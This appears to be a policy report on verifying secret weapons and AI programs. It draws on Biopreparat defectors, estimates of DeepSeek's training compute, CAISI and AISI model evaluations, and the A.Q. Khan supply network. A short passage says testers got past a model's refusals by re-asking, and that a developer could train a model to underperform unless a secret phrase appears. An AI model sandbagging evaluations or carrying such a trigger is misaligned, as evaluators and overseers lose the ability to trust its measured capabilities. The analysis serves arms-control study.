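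Senior defectors know some things firsthand and much else by hearsay. In a January 2000 letter in the Meselson Archive (2000), the writer accepted Alibek's account of his own work at Stepnogorsk but was more reserved about much else he said. Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat's staff learned some of what they knew about the program's planning from military scientists who talked at work or while relaxing. Nobody of comparable rank has described the military's own institutes, which remain closed to outsiders. Under President Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have returned to claiming that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

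### How many people would know about a secret training run

The outside of a data center reveals just as little about the work inside, so insiders could matter as much for AI. Baker and colleagues argue that large projects are hard to keep secret, and to support this they counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced three well-known models. The table applies two illustrative disclosure rates to those counts and to a hypothetical team of 30.

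| Project | People | Chance of at least one disclosure a year, if each person's chance is 0.5% | The same, if each person's chance is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vetted team | 30 | 14% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 76% | 13% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 99.8% | 47% |

If each of 287 people has a 0.5% chance of disclosing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 76% (1 − 0.995^287). Over three months, which could be long enough for a prohibited training run, the chance of a disclosure drops to 30%.

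Nobody knows the true rate, and the headcounts are rough. The three companies did not define a contributor in the same way, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who supplied the computing infrastructure. The lists probably also omit people who build and maintain data centers. But many of the people named would have known only their own part of the project and might not have recognized a violation.

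### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues share an employer, a security service and often a view of the enemy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has chosen and frightened its staff so well that nobody will ever talk, and otherwise each person has a 1% chance of talking in a year. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance of a disclosure among 287 people falls from 76% to 47%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many people the project employs.

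Biopreparat is strong evidence against the argument that large projects leak. If it employed an average of only 10,000 people between 1972 and 1989, a low figure given Davis's estimate, they worked 170,000 person-years before the first major defection. At that rate, roughly 0.0006% per person per year, a group of 287 would have about a 0.2% chance of a disclosure each year. Western services may have had lesser sources who are still secret, and few Soviet citizens could travel abroad, so people were surely more willing to talk than this rate implies. AI researchers today travel and change jobs much more freely, but a government breaking an agreement could restrict those who worked on the violation.

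Staff also have to know that they are breaking a rule. Davis suspected that some of the people he met in 1991 had never heard of the convention. Likewise, an engineer could work on a training run for months without knowing that his government had declared it at half its real size.

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs that would deal with part of this. Employees could privately check declarations about their own work and tell the other side's representatives if something was wrong. Because a government could monitor their phones and computers, they would regularly visit a building secured by the verifying side. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had reported a problem. The two governments would agree in advance on what an employee could reveal, excluding copies of models, data or code.

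Financial rewards could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for accusations that someone else could confirm. The programs work only if the host government lets its employees attend. Baker and colleagues admit that a determined government might defeat the arrangement by finding enough loyal people and dividing the work finely enough.

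### Vetting and surveillance of staff

Some people in AI may be unusually willing to talk. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that some worry less about competition between countries than about AI destroying humanity. He would have American officers tell them that only the United States can ensure careful development. A researcher with those worries might be even more willing to help enforce an agreement, since doing so would not require favoring a foreign country.

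Meeting such a source is getting harder. Mulligan describes how AI can search camera footage and phone data for signs of espionage, recognize anyone who passes close to a known intelligence officer, and review months of recorded movements. He thinks this surveillance has limits, because no security service can investigate everyone who drops a paper cup in case it contains a memory card. But a service can check everything dropped by people it already suspects, and it could use the same tools to follow a few dozen AI researchers very closely.

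Companies also have good reasons to watch their staff. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, Mint's *AI national security threat* reports, and an American advocacy group wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. In early October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case in a warning about espionage but did not say a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

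In July, former officials told Congress that American agencies were not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Closer screening of staff, like better network security, would also make verification harder, because another government would be less likely to learn from an insider that a company was breaking an agreement.

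### False defectors

A source may also lie, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did about germ weapons before the 2003 war. Mulligan expects AI to make such lies more common. A fabricator used to need a good memory and an inventive mind, and he usually needed an intelligence service's help to forge convincing documents or photographs. Now a language model running on his own computer can write a consistent story from real names and his own earlier reports, and other models can produce the photographs.

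Mulligan hopes AI will also help to catch liars. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects worse results in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, a significant share of the people the system cleared would be lying if honest sources were rare. If 10 of every 100 volunteers were honest and the system misjudged 2% of each group, it would clear about 10 honest people and 2 liars, so roughly one in six of those cleared would be lying.

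A defector's story is safer to trust once it has been checked against other evidence. Pasechnik described a network of institutes that foreigners could eventually visit, and Alibek, who had held a different post in the program, later supported his account. Someone who reports a secret AI training run can name the building, the chip supplier and the colleagues who worked on it, and another intelligence service can investigate each of these. Any training logs he brings are weaker evidence because he or his government could have fabricated them.

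### Automation and the number of insiders

The automation that Baker and colleagues expect to shrink AI teams has already begun. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they had led. Help Net Security reported the same month that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

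These figures describe tasks, so a company whose models lead a quarter of the work may be doing more research with the same staff. But a government could use the same tools to run a secret project with very few people, which would make verification harder. If 30 people could do what once took 287, the yearly chance of a disclosure at the 0.5% rate would fall from 76% to 14%, and a security service could vet and watch 30 people far more thoroughly.

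Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse prohibited work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the person who removed it might disclose the violation. They also expect that even if AI does all the engineering, some human staff will remain, including senior managers and the crews who build and maintain data centers. A technician or a chip supplier could reveal that a hidden data center exists, but would probably not know what the model inside it could do.

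## DeepSeek and the difference between finding a training run and judging a model

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained further to work through problems step by step. R1 performed about as well as leading American models, apparently at a much lower cost, and investors around the world sold technology stocks.

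A government watching a foreign AI program wants to know whether a large training run is under way and what the resulting model can do, but it can find the run and still learn little about the model. DeepSeek is a useful case because it published the weights of V3 and R1 and described how it trained them, so anyone can compare what a foreign intelligence service might have seen at the time with what the models can do. A service could plausibly have found the run that produced V3, but it could easily have missed the further training behind R1, which took only about 5% as much computing time.

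### Estimating the computation

An analyst can estimate the computation in a training run from the hardware:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The analyst can also start from the model:

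training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short word or part of a longer one. To predict the next token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per weight per token.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies the numbers. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design that engineers call mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

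6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who did not know about the design and counted all 671 billion parameters would get an answer 18 times too high.

The hardware formula gives an outsider a less precise estimate. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. An H800 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, so the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. The two formulas agree if utilization was about 34%. An analyst who could only guess that utilization was between 20% and 50% would have estimated 1.9 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chips can run twice as fast, so the analyst would have been unsure of the peak speed too.

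The two formulas are most useful together, to check what a developer declares. If the declared parameters and tokens implied 10^24 FLOP but the chips had run long enough to perform three times as much, the developer would have to explain the difference.

At DeepSeek's pace, V3's training run passed 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in its third week. But the whole run used only about a third of the 10^25 FLOP that Wasil and colleagues gave for the largest systems of that year.

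### How much an outsider could see

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Training, including the later stages, took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek's report does not give the power consumption, but if each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster drew about 3 megawatts. On Scher and colleagues' scale, a cluster of this size falls between "unclear" and "probably relatively easy" to find.

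*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2 in the United States as the largest data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly 300 times the power V3 needed. No developer could divide the work neatly enough to use the whole site as efficiently as DeepSeek used its cluster, but if one could, a run of V3's size would take under five hours. The same run could also use a small part of the site for two months and account for about 0.3% of its electricity. The site's electricity use would then give almost no sign of the run, even though a satellite could easily find the building.

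### What evidence from inside would prove

If a foreign intelligence service had broken into DeepSeek's network or recruited someone there in late 2024, the information it obtained would determine what it could prove.

| Evidence | What it could establish about V3 | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule, the record of which chips worked on what and when | About 2,000 chips ran together for eight weeks, enough for roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Whether the training succeeded and how good the model was |
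| Internal messages | Who ordered the run, what it was for and what staff thought of the results | Whether the staff were right |
| Purchase records | DeepSeek had at least 2,048 suitable chips | What it used them for and whether it had others |
| Test results | V3 reached certain scores on certain tests | What it could do with better instructions, more attempts or further training |
| A copy of the weights | The model's size and, once the service ran it, much of what it could do | How much text and computation went into it |

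The job schedule is the best evidence of a run. V3's schedule would have been unusually easy to read, because DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart training from an earlier version of the model. Many runs stop and restart. A developer that wanted to hide a run could also split it into hundreds of short jobs with unremarkable names.

Purchase records come earlier, often before a data center is running. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centers need. Such a surplus would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that anyone was training a prohibited model, since companies also use these chips to run models for customers.

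Of the items in the table, only messages could show that managers knew they were breaking an agreement. This matters if the other government claims that a violation was an accident or the work of one company.

Anyone who has V3's weights can work out that the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, but the weights don't record how many tokens it was trained on. Training a model of that design takes less than 10^24 FLOP if the developer uses fewer than 4.5 trillion tokens. A service that had stolen V3 could argue that a model this good probably needed more text than that, but it could not prove from the weights that DeepSeek had used 14.8 trillion tokens. V3's training text extended to July 2024, so the service could use the model's knowledge of recent events to show that training had not ended much earlier.

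### Why computation is a poor guide to ability

To make R1, DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to answer questions well. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and science whose answers a computer could check, without showing it how a person would solve them. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Software scored them, mostly on whether the final answer was correct, and then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely.

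According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the method, the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting score slightly understates V3's ability, since the finished V3 had more training than the base model. Even so, the gain was very large for the computation involved. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. The final R1, which DeepSeek also trained to write more readably and handle other kinds of request, took about 80 more hours. Including data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.788 million for V3. If the chips worked as efficiently as they had on V3, R1 added less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

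A rule that covered only new runs above 10^24 FLOP would have missed R1. V3's weights were also public, so anyone with a few hundred good chips and the right engineers could have tried similar further training in a small building.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can take even less compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, many of them written by R1, to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had published, and reports strong gains in reasoning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, a model with 32 billion parameters needed about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's total. That estimate leaves out the compute used for the model that wrote the examples, which someone else may have supplied. The US government accuses Chinese developers of using American models this way without permission.

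Better algorithms also weaken the link between computation and ability. V3 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and using all of them would take 18 times as much arithmetic. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An owner can also get better results from a finished model without changing its weights. When R1-Zero answered each competition problem 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This required 16 times as much computation. Tools can have a similar effect, since a model that can run programs and read error messages will fix mistakes it would otherwise leave in its code.

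Computation still matters. R1's training built on a strong base model that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, and a limit on computation can slow down a country that has no good model to start from. But an intelligence service that knows only the size of a training run can't predict with much confidence how capable the resulting model will be.

### The surprise in Washington

R1 seems to have surprised the US government. The Washington Times (2025) reported remarks by Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. Mulligan called this a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the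 government.

OpenAI's estimate of its lead was therefore about right, but it hadn't expected a Chinese competitor to be the first to catch up. That suggests a failure to follow particular companies more than a failure to understand how fast the field was moving.

The evidence about the intelligence agencies is weaker. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which noted that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The Cipher Brief inferred that the agencies had not done enough research to warn them. That may be right, but policymakers sometimes overlook warnings and may find it convenient to say they never received one. The agencies' assessments from late 2024 would show whether they gave a warning.

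Part of the warning was public. The V3 report, published in December, mentions that DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning using a model from its "R1 series". A reader who knew the field could have inferred that DeepSeek already had a reasoning model good enough to teach V3. This required no spying, but someone had to read a long technical paper by a company that most officials had probably never heard of.

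### The dispute over DeepSeek's resources

Much of the shock came from the price. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when a revised version of the R1 paper appeared in Nature with a cost of $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* notes that the January version had not included the figure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 covers only the further training and comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

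TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports doubts among industry experts about these numbers, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

Some of this disagreement is about which costs to count. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million to buy, more than ten times DeepSeek's figure for renting them for the run. Salaries, failed experiments and other chips would add to that. Even if DeepSeek's figure is accurate, an analyst could learn very little from it about what the company had spent.

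According to The Decoder, US officials suspected DeepSeek of holding H100 chips that export rules prohibited it from having. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before American restrictions on them took effect, and DeepSeek disclosed that it had also used older A100s for preliminary experiments on a smaller model. Neither statement rules out other chips, legal or smuggled. Even a truthful account of one training run shows only the minimum number of chips a company owns, and a government worried about the next run would care more about the total.

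### What government testers found

Once DeepSeek had released its models as "open weight", meaning that anyone can download them, other governments could test them without spying. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation that compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026.

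| Tester and date | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, and furthest behind in software and cyber tasks |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind overall |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai | Similar overall to an American model released 6 months earlier, and in cyber tasks to one released 4 months earlier |
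| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |

CAISI's estimates in months come from a method that schools use to compare students who have taken different exams. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

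A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the test results. CAISI measures how far behind a Chinese model is by finding the date when American models reached the same ability. In the May evaluation, CAISI put GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

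The result depends heavily on the tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model may do well on a public test partly because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training text.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's tests put the gap at eight. An intercepted message can therefore mislead even when its writer is honest. A memo that accurately repeated DeepSeek's scores to its managers would have led a foreign reader to underestimate the gap by six months.

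CAISI is hardly neutral either. It works for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and the Commerce Secretary presented its first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI reduced the room for bias in the V4 evaluation by choosing its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 to check that it was running the models properly. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks agree fairly well with CAISI's.

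In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, and asked why. If governments release only the results that suit them, outsiders will have less reason to believe any of them.

Popular rankings can give a very different impression. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, which is based on the answers people prefer. CAISI and AISI then tested K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models in offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both findings can be true, but a government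 would learn little from the ranking about the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks, or from the cyber tests about whether Chinese models could win customers.

### Why tests can understate a model

A test score is a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because small details of the test can lower the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured GLM-5.2's mathematics using instructions that Z.ai had written for the purpose, which mostly told the model how to format its answer. Without them, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on a well-known programming benchmark, and thinks the likely causes are its instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools, and its limits on how much text the model may process.

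The number of attempts matters even more when successes are rare. AISI has built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If K3's true success rate is 10%, testers who ran five attempts would have a 59% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tried 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Repeated attempts need not cost much, since AISI calculates that one long attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about $1.19 at advertised prices.

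AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. It also can't always tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the simulated attack, which could have been because it lacked hacking skill or because it had trouble keeping track of a long task. Better software around the model might quickly fix the second problem.

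Refusals can also hide ability. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this just by asking again. Someone with the weights can remove most refusals. A developer that expected foreign tests could train a model to perform badly unless the instructions contained a secret phrase.

A high score on a well-designed private test is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks that ability.

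### Stolen weights as evidence and as a prize

The best way around these problems is to have the weights. CAISI downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 and ran the model on servers it controlled instead of using Z.ai's online service. It could choose the instructions and the number of attempts, and Z.ai could not watch the tests or secretly swap in a different model. CAISI could do this because Z.ai had published the weights. To get equally good evidence about an unreleased model, a foreign government would have to steal its weights.

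The theft would also give that government the model itself. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. An intelligence service that copied it before release would have obtained the product of 2.788 million chip-hours. It could then have added R1-style training for about 5% more chip-hours, or used the model's outputs to train its own models. A more capable model is more useful to test but also more tempting to keep, and the service could never convincingly give it back, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

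Querying the model instead of copying it would give away less. A service could pose as a customer if the model was on sale. For an unreleased model, it would need covert access to the developer's machines or the developer's consent. Some tests involve very little text. CAISI's mathematics benchmarks have between 30 and 58 problems each, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for distillation, so a few such tests would help little in copying a model. Long tests are riskier because they can involve far more text. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, so ten attempts could use a billion. That is about a quarter of the 4 billion tokens in DeepSeek's distillation examples, on the assumption above about their length, though much of the text in a long test is text the model reads rather than writes.

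### Models that outsiders have not tested

CAISI and AISI measure the gap between models that companies have released. An agreement on dangerous AI would also have to cover unreleased models, which may be considerably better.

DeepSeek's history shows, on a small scale, how testing a public model can miss a developer's best work. When DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, it had already used an R1-series model to improve V3. Anyone who tested V3 that month to measure DeepSeek's reasoning ability would have missed the company's best work by a few weeks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. A Chinese developer that held back its best model for six months could be six months closer to the American models on the market than any public test suggested. American companies also have unreleased models, so the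 true gap could be smaller or larger than the published one.

Foreign governments know as much as they do about DeepSeek mainly because it published the model's weights, the number of chips, the length of the training run and the amount of training text. Almost every calculation above depends on that information. A developer breaking an agreement would have every reason to publish none of it, and other governments would then have to work from whatever job schedules, messages and purchase records they could get.

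## The A.Q. Khan network and intelligence from suppliers

A secret weapons program usually has to buy equipment abroad, and its purchases can expose it. The best-documented case involves Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold technology for enriching uranium to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British intelligence learned most of what they knew about Libya's nuclear program by penetrating Khan's supply network.

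### Why purchases expose a program

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form used in bombs. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier remainder. Each machine separates very little, so a weapons program needs thousands of them, with rotors, bearings and valves made to very fine tolerances. Few companies can make these parts, and many governments require a license to export them.

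The quantities ordered are also revealing. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, mention an order for 1,500 specialized valves from the Tinners, a Swiss family. Few civilian customers would need that many valves, which were worth up to 2,000 Swiss francs each, or 3 million francs in total.

Buyers try to disguise such orders. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan hid prohibited centrifuge parts inside larger "junk" orders, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*. When his network supplied other countries, it divided the work among workshops by type of part. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Malaysian company SCOPE had a contract for thousands of aluminum components of 14 types. A workshop that made only a few of the parts might not realize what they were for. Middlemen then sent the goods through Dubai, where fewer people would ask about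 them.

These precautions make each transaction look more innocent, but they also involve more workshops, shipping agents and banks, and an intelligence service can watch any of them. A supplier can lead the service to customers it had not suspected, and a customer can lead it to other suppliers.

International inspectors need help from intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an older inspection system focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

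### Khan's customers

Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in uranium enrichment, and in 1976 he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Until 2001 he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, with so little outside oversight that he could use its suppliers for his own business.

Khan's first major customer was Iran, which received help with centrifuges in 1987. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) describes a December 2003 letter to his wife in which Khan recalled sending Iran drawings and some components, and thought he must have received $1 million. His associate B.S.A. Tahir later told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Khan also wrote in the letter that North Korea obtained drawings and machines in the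 late 1990s, after he had passed $3 million from its government to a Pakistani general.

Khan offered Libya centrifuges in 1984, but Libya turned him down because it decided that it lacked the people and the money, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Libya began a secret program in earnest in 1995 and eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, a figure the Los Angeles Times took from a 2004 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The network also sold Libya a nuclear weapon design.

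Khan blamed Pakistan's generals for the sales and later claimed that he had only followed government orders. Albright and Rietz give that claim little credence. They believe he supplied Iran and Libya without official authority and exceeded what the government had approved for North Korea. Foreign investigators could not question him to settle the matter. He confessed on television in February 2004, President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he remained under house arrest. Invoices and shipping records can identify a seller, but they rarely show whether his government approved the sale.

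### The Tinners and the CIA

The CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, penetrated the network over several years. Their best-known sources were Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco.

Accounts differ on when the Tinners began working with the CIA. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later persuaded his father and brother to join him, according to Dawn. At the family's trial in 2012, Friedrich said he had made the first contact himself, and his answers suggested that the cooperation began only in 2003. The family had a $1 million contract with a CIA front company, dated June 18, 2003. According to Swissinfo, a Swiss parliamentary report states that six CIA agents visited Marco on June 21 with what they said was a search warrant and got him to cooperate. If both dates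 are right, the contract predates the visit by three days.

The Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's nuclear weapons program from the late 1990s until June 2003. The judges thought the family had worked for the CIA mainly out of fear and for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them. A source with selfish motives can still be useful, and the CIA could check the family's claims against the goods the network shipped. But a source who is still in the business may have reason to hide his own sales.

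Protecting the Tinners damaged the historical record. American officials pressed Switzerland not to prosecute them, and the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from surviving copies. The International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up* reports two investigative journalists' argument that the lost evidence could have helped UN investigators establish how far Khan's business had spread, and that Washington wanted it destroyed to hide the CIA's mistakes. The files would probably also have helped show when the Tinners were recruited.

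### The diversion of the BBC China

In the fall of 2003 the CIA and MI6 learned that a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Stopping it would warn Khan that someone had discovered his business, so the Americans first approached Pakistan.

Tobey (2017) recounts in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that CIA director George Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel on September 25 and showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tenet told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets and said, "We know this because we stole them from him." Musharraf was perhaps the ideal person to show stolen documents to, because his government had the originals and could check them, while a newspaper reader could not have told whether the blueprints were genuine.

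On October 3, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at Taranto in southern Italy. The authorities removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, which the cargo papers listed as "used machine parts".

The seizure partly solved the problem of proving a violation without exposing the source of the intelligence. Engineers could examine the parts and see what they were for, whether or not they trusted the CIA. The governments did not have to explain how they knew which ship to stop, although Khan's associates could guess that someone had talked or intercepted their messages. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, calls the parts definitive proof that Libya had a secret enrichment program.

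### How much the seizure influenced Libya

Libya was already talking to the two governments. In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, had told the British that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. The talks stalled over verification. In September Qadhafi became agitated when the Americans and British suggested inspections, though he said "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

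Four days after the seizure, a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with it. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They then agreed to let American and British experts visit from October 19, but withheld information about much of the nuclear program until the two governments presented more evidence in late November. During a second visit in December, they acknowledged the weapons program and the design they had bought from Khan. On December 19, Libya publicly renounced its banned weapons.

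The commission considers the seizure a critical factor in the decision. Others stress Libya's wish to escape sanctions and attract investment in its oil industry, or its fear after the invasion of Iraq. The commission also suggests that slow progress toward a bomb may have made the program easier to give up. Tobey also credits export controls and the treaties against these weapons, which raised Libya's costs and gave other governments grounds to punish it.

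The seizure helps to explain why Libya admitted foreign experts so soon afterward, but not why it had opened talks seven months earlier. The seizure also made partial disclosure riskier, because the Libyans no longer knew how much the other side had discovered.

The quiet handling of the seizure also helped. Saif later said it had convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him. American officials afterward disagreed about what deserved credit for the interception. Condoleezza Rice credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a program in which governments cooperate to stop illicit weapons shipments, while Tenet wrote that the program had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without the program, but that German and Italian membership made this easier.

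### What the purchases did not show

Inspections in Libya confirmed most of what the services had learned about its nuclear purchases, including the uranium compound it had bought to feed the centrifuges. But the American agencies badly misjudged how well Libya could use this equipment. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. In 2001, after learning more about its foreign suppliers, they changed the date to 2007.

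Their estimate assumed continued foreign help, and the CIA warned of serious technical obstacles. Even so, the commission found that analysts had often equated buying equipment with being able to make it work. They had far more intelligence on purchases than on Libya's engineers and factories, which may be why they gave the purchases too much weight. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI chips, since a country can own thousands without having anyone who can train a leading model on them.

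Libya never enriched any uranium. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on its centrifuges, but their report suggested that Libya had not tested the machines with nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association. So the traces probably came with the equipment. Without the inspection, an intelligence service that obtained a sample could easily have concluded that Libya's program was much further along than it was.

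The services' knowledge of the deliveries was also incomplete. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that they had failed to detect another shipment, which came to light the following March. In June 2004 a State Department official said that some components Libya had ordered were missing. Khan's suppliers might have cheated Libya or taken the parts back, or someone else might have them. The last possibility was the most worrying because it could have meant that the network had an unknown customer.

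Information from suppliers could still expose a false declaration. Libya first told the IAEA that it had decided in 1995 to seek Khan's help. Members of the network gave the agency information that did not fit this account, and Libya then admitted that the contacts had begun about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

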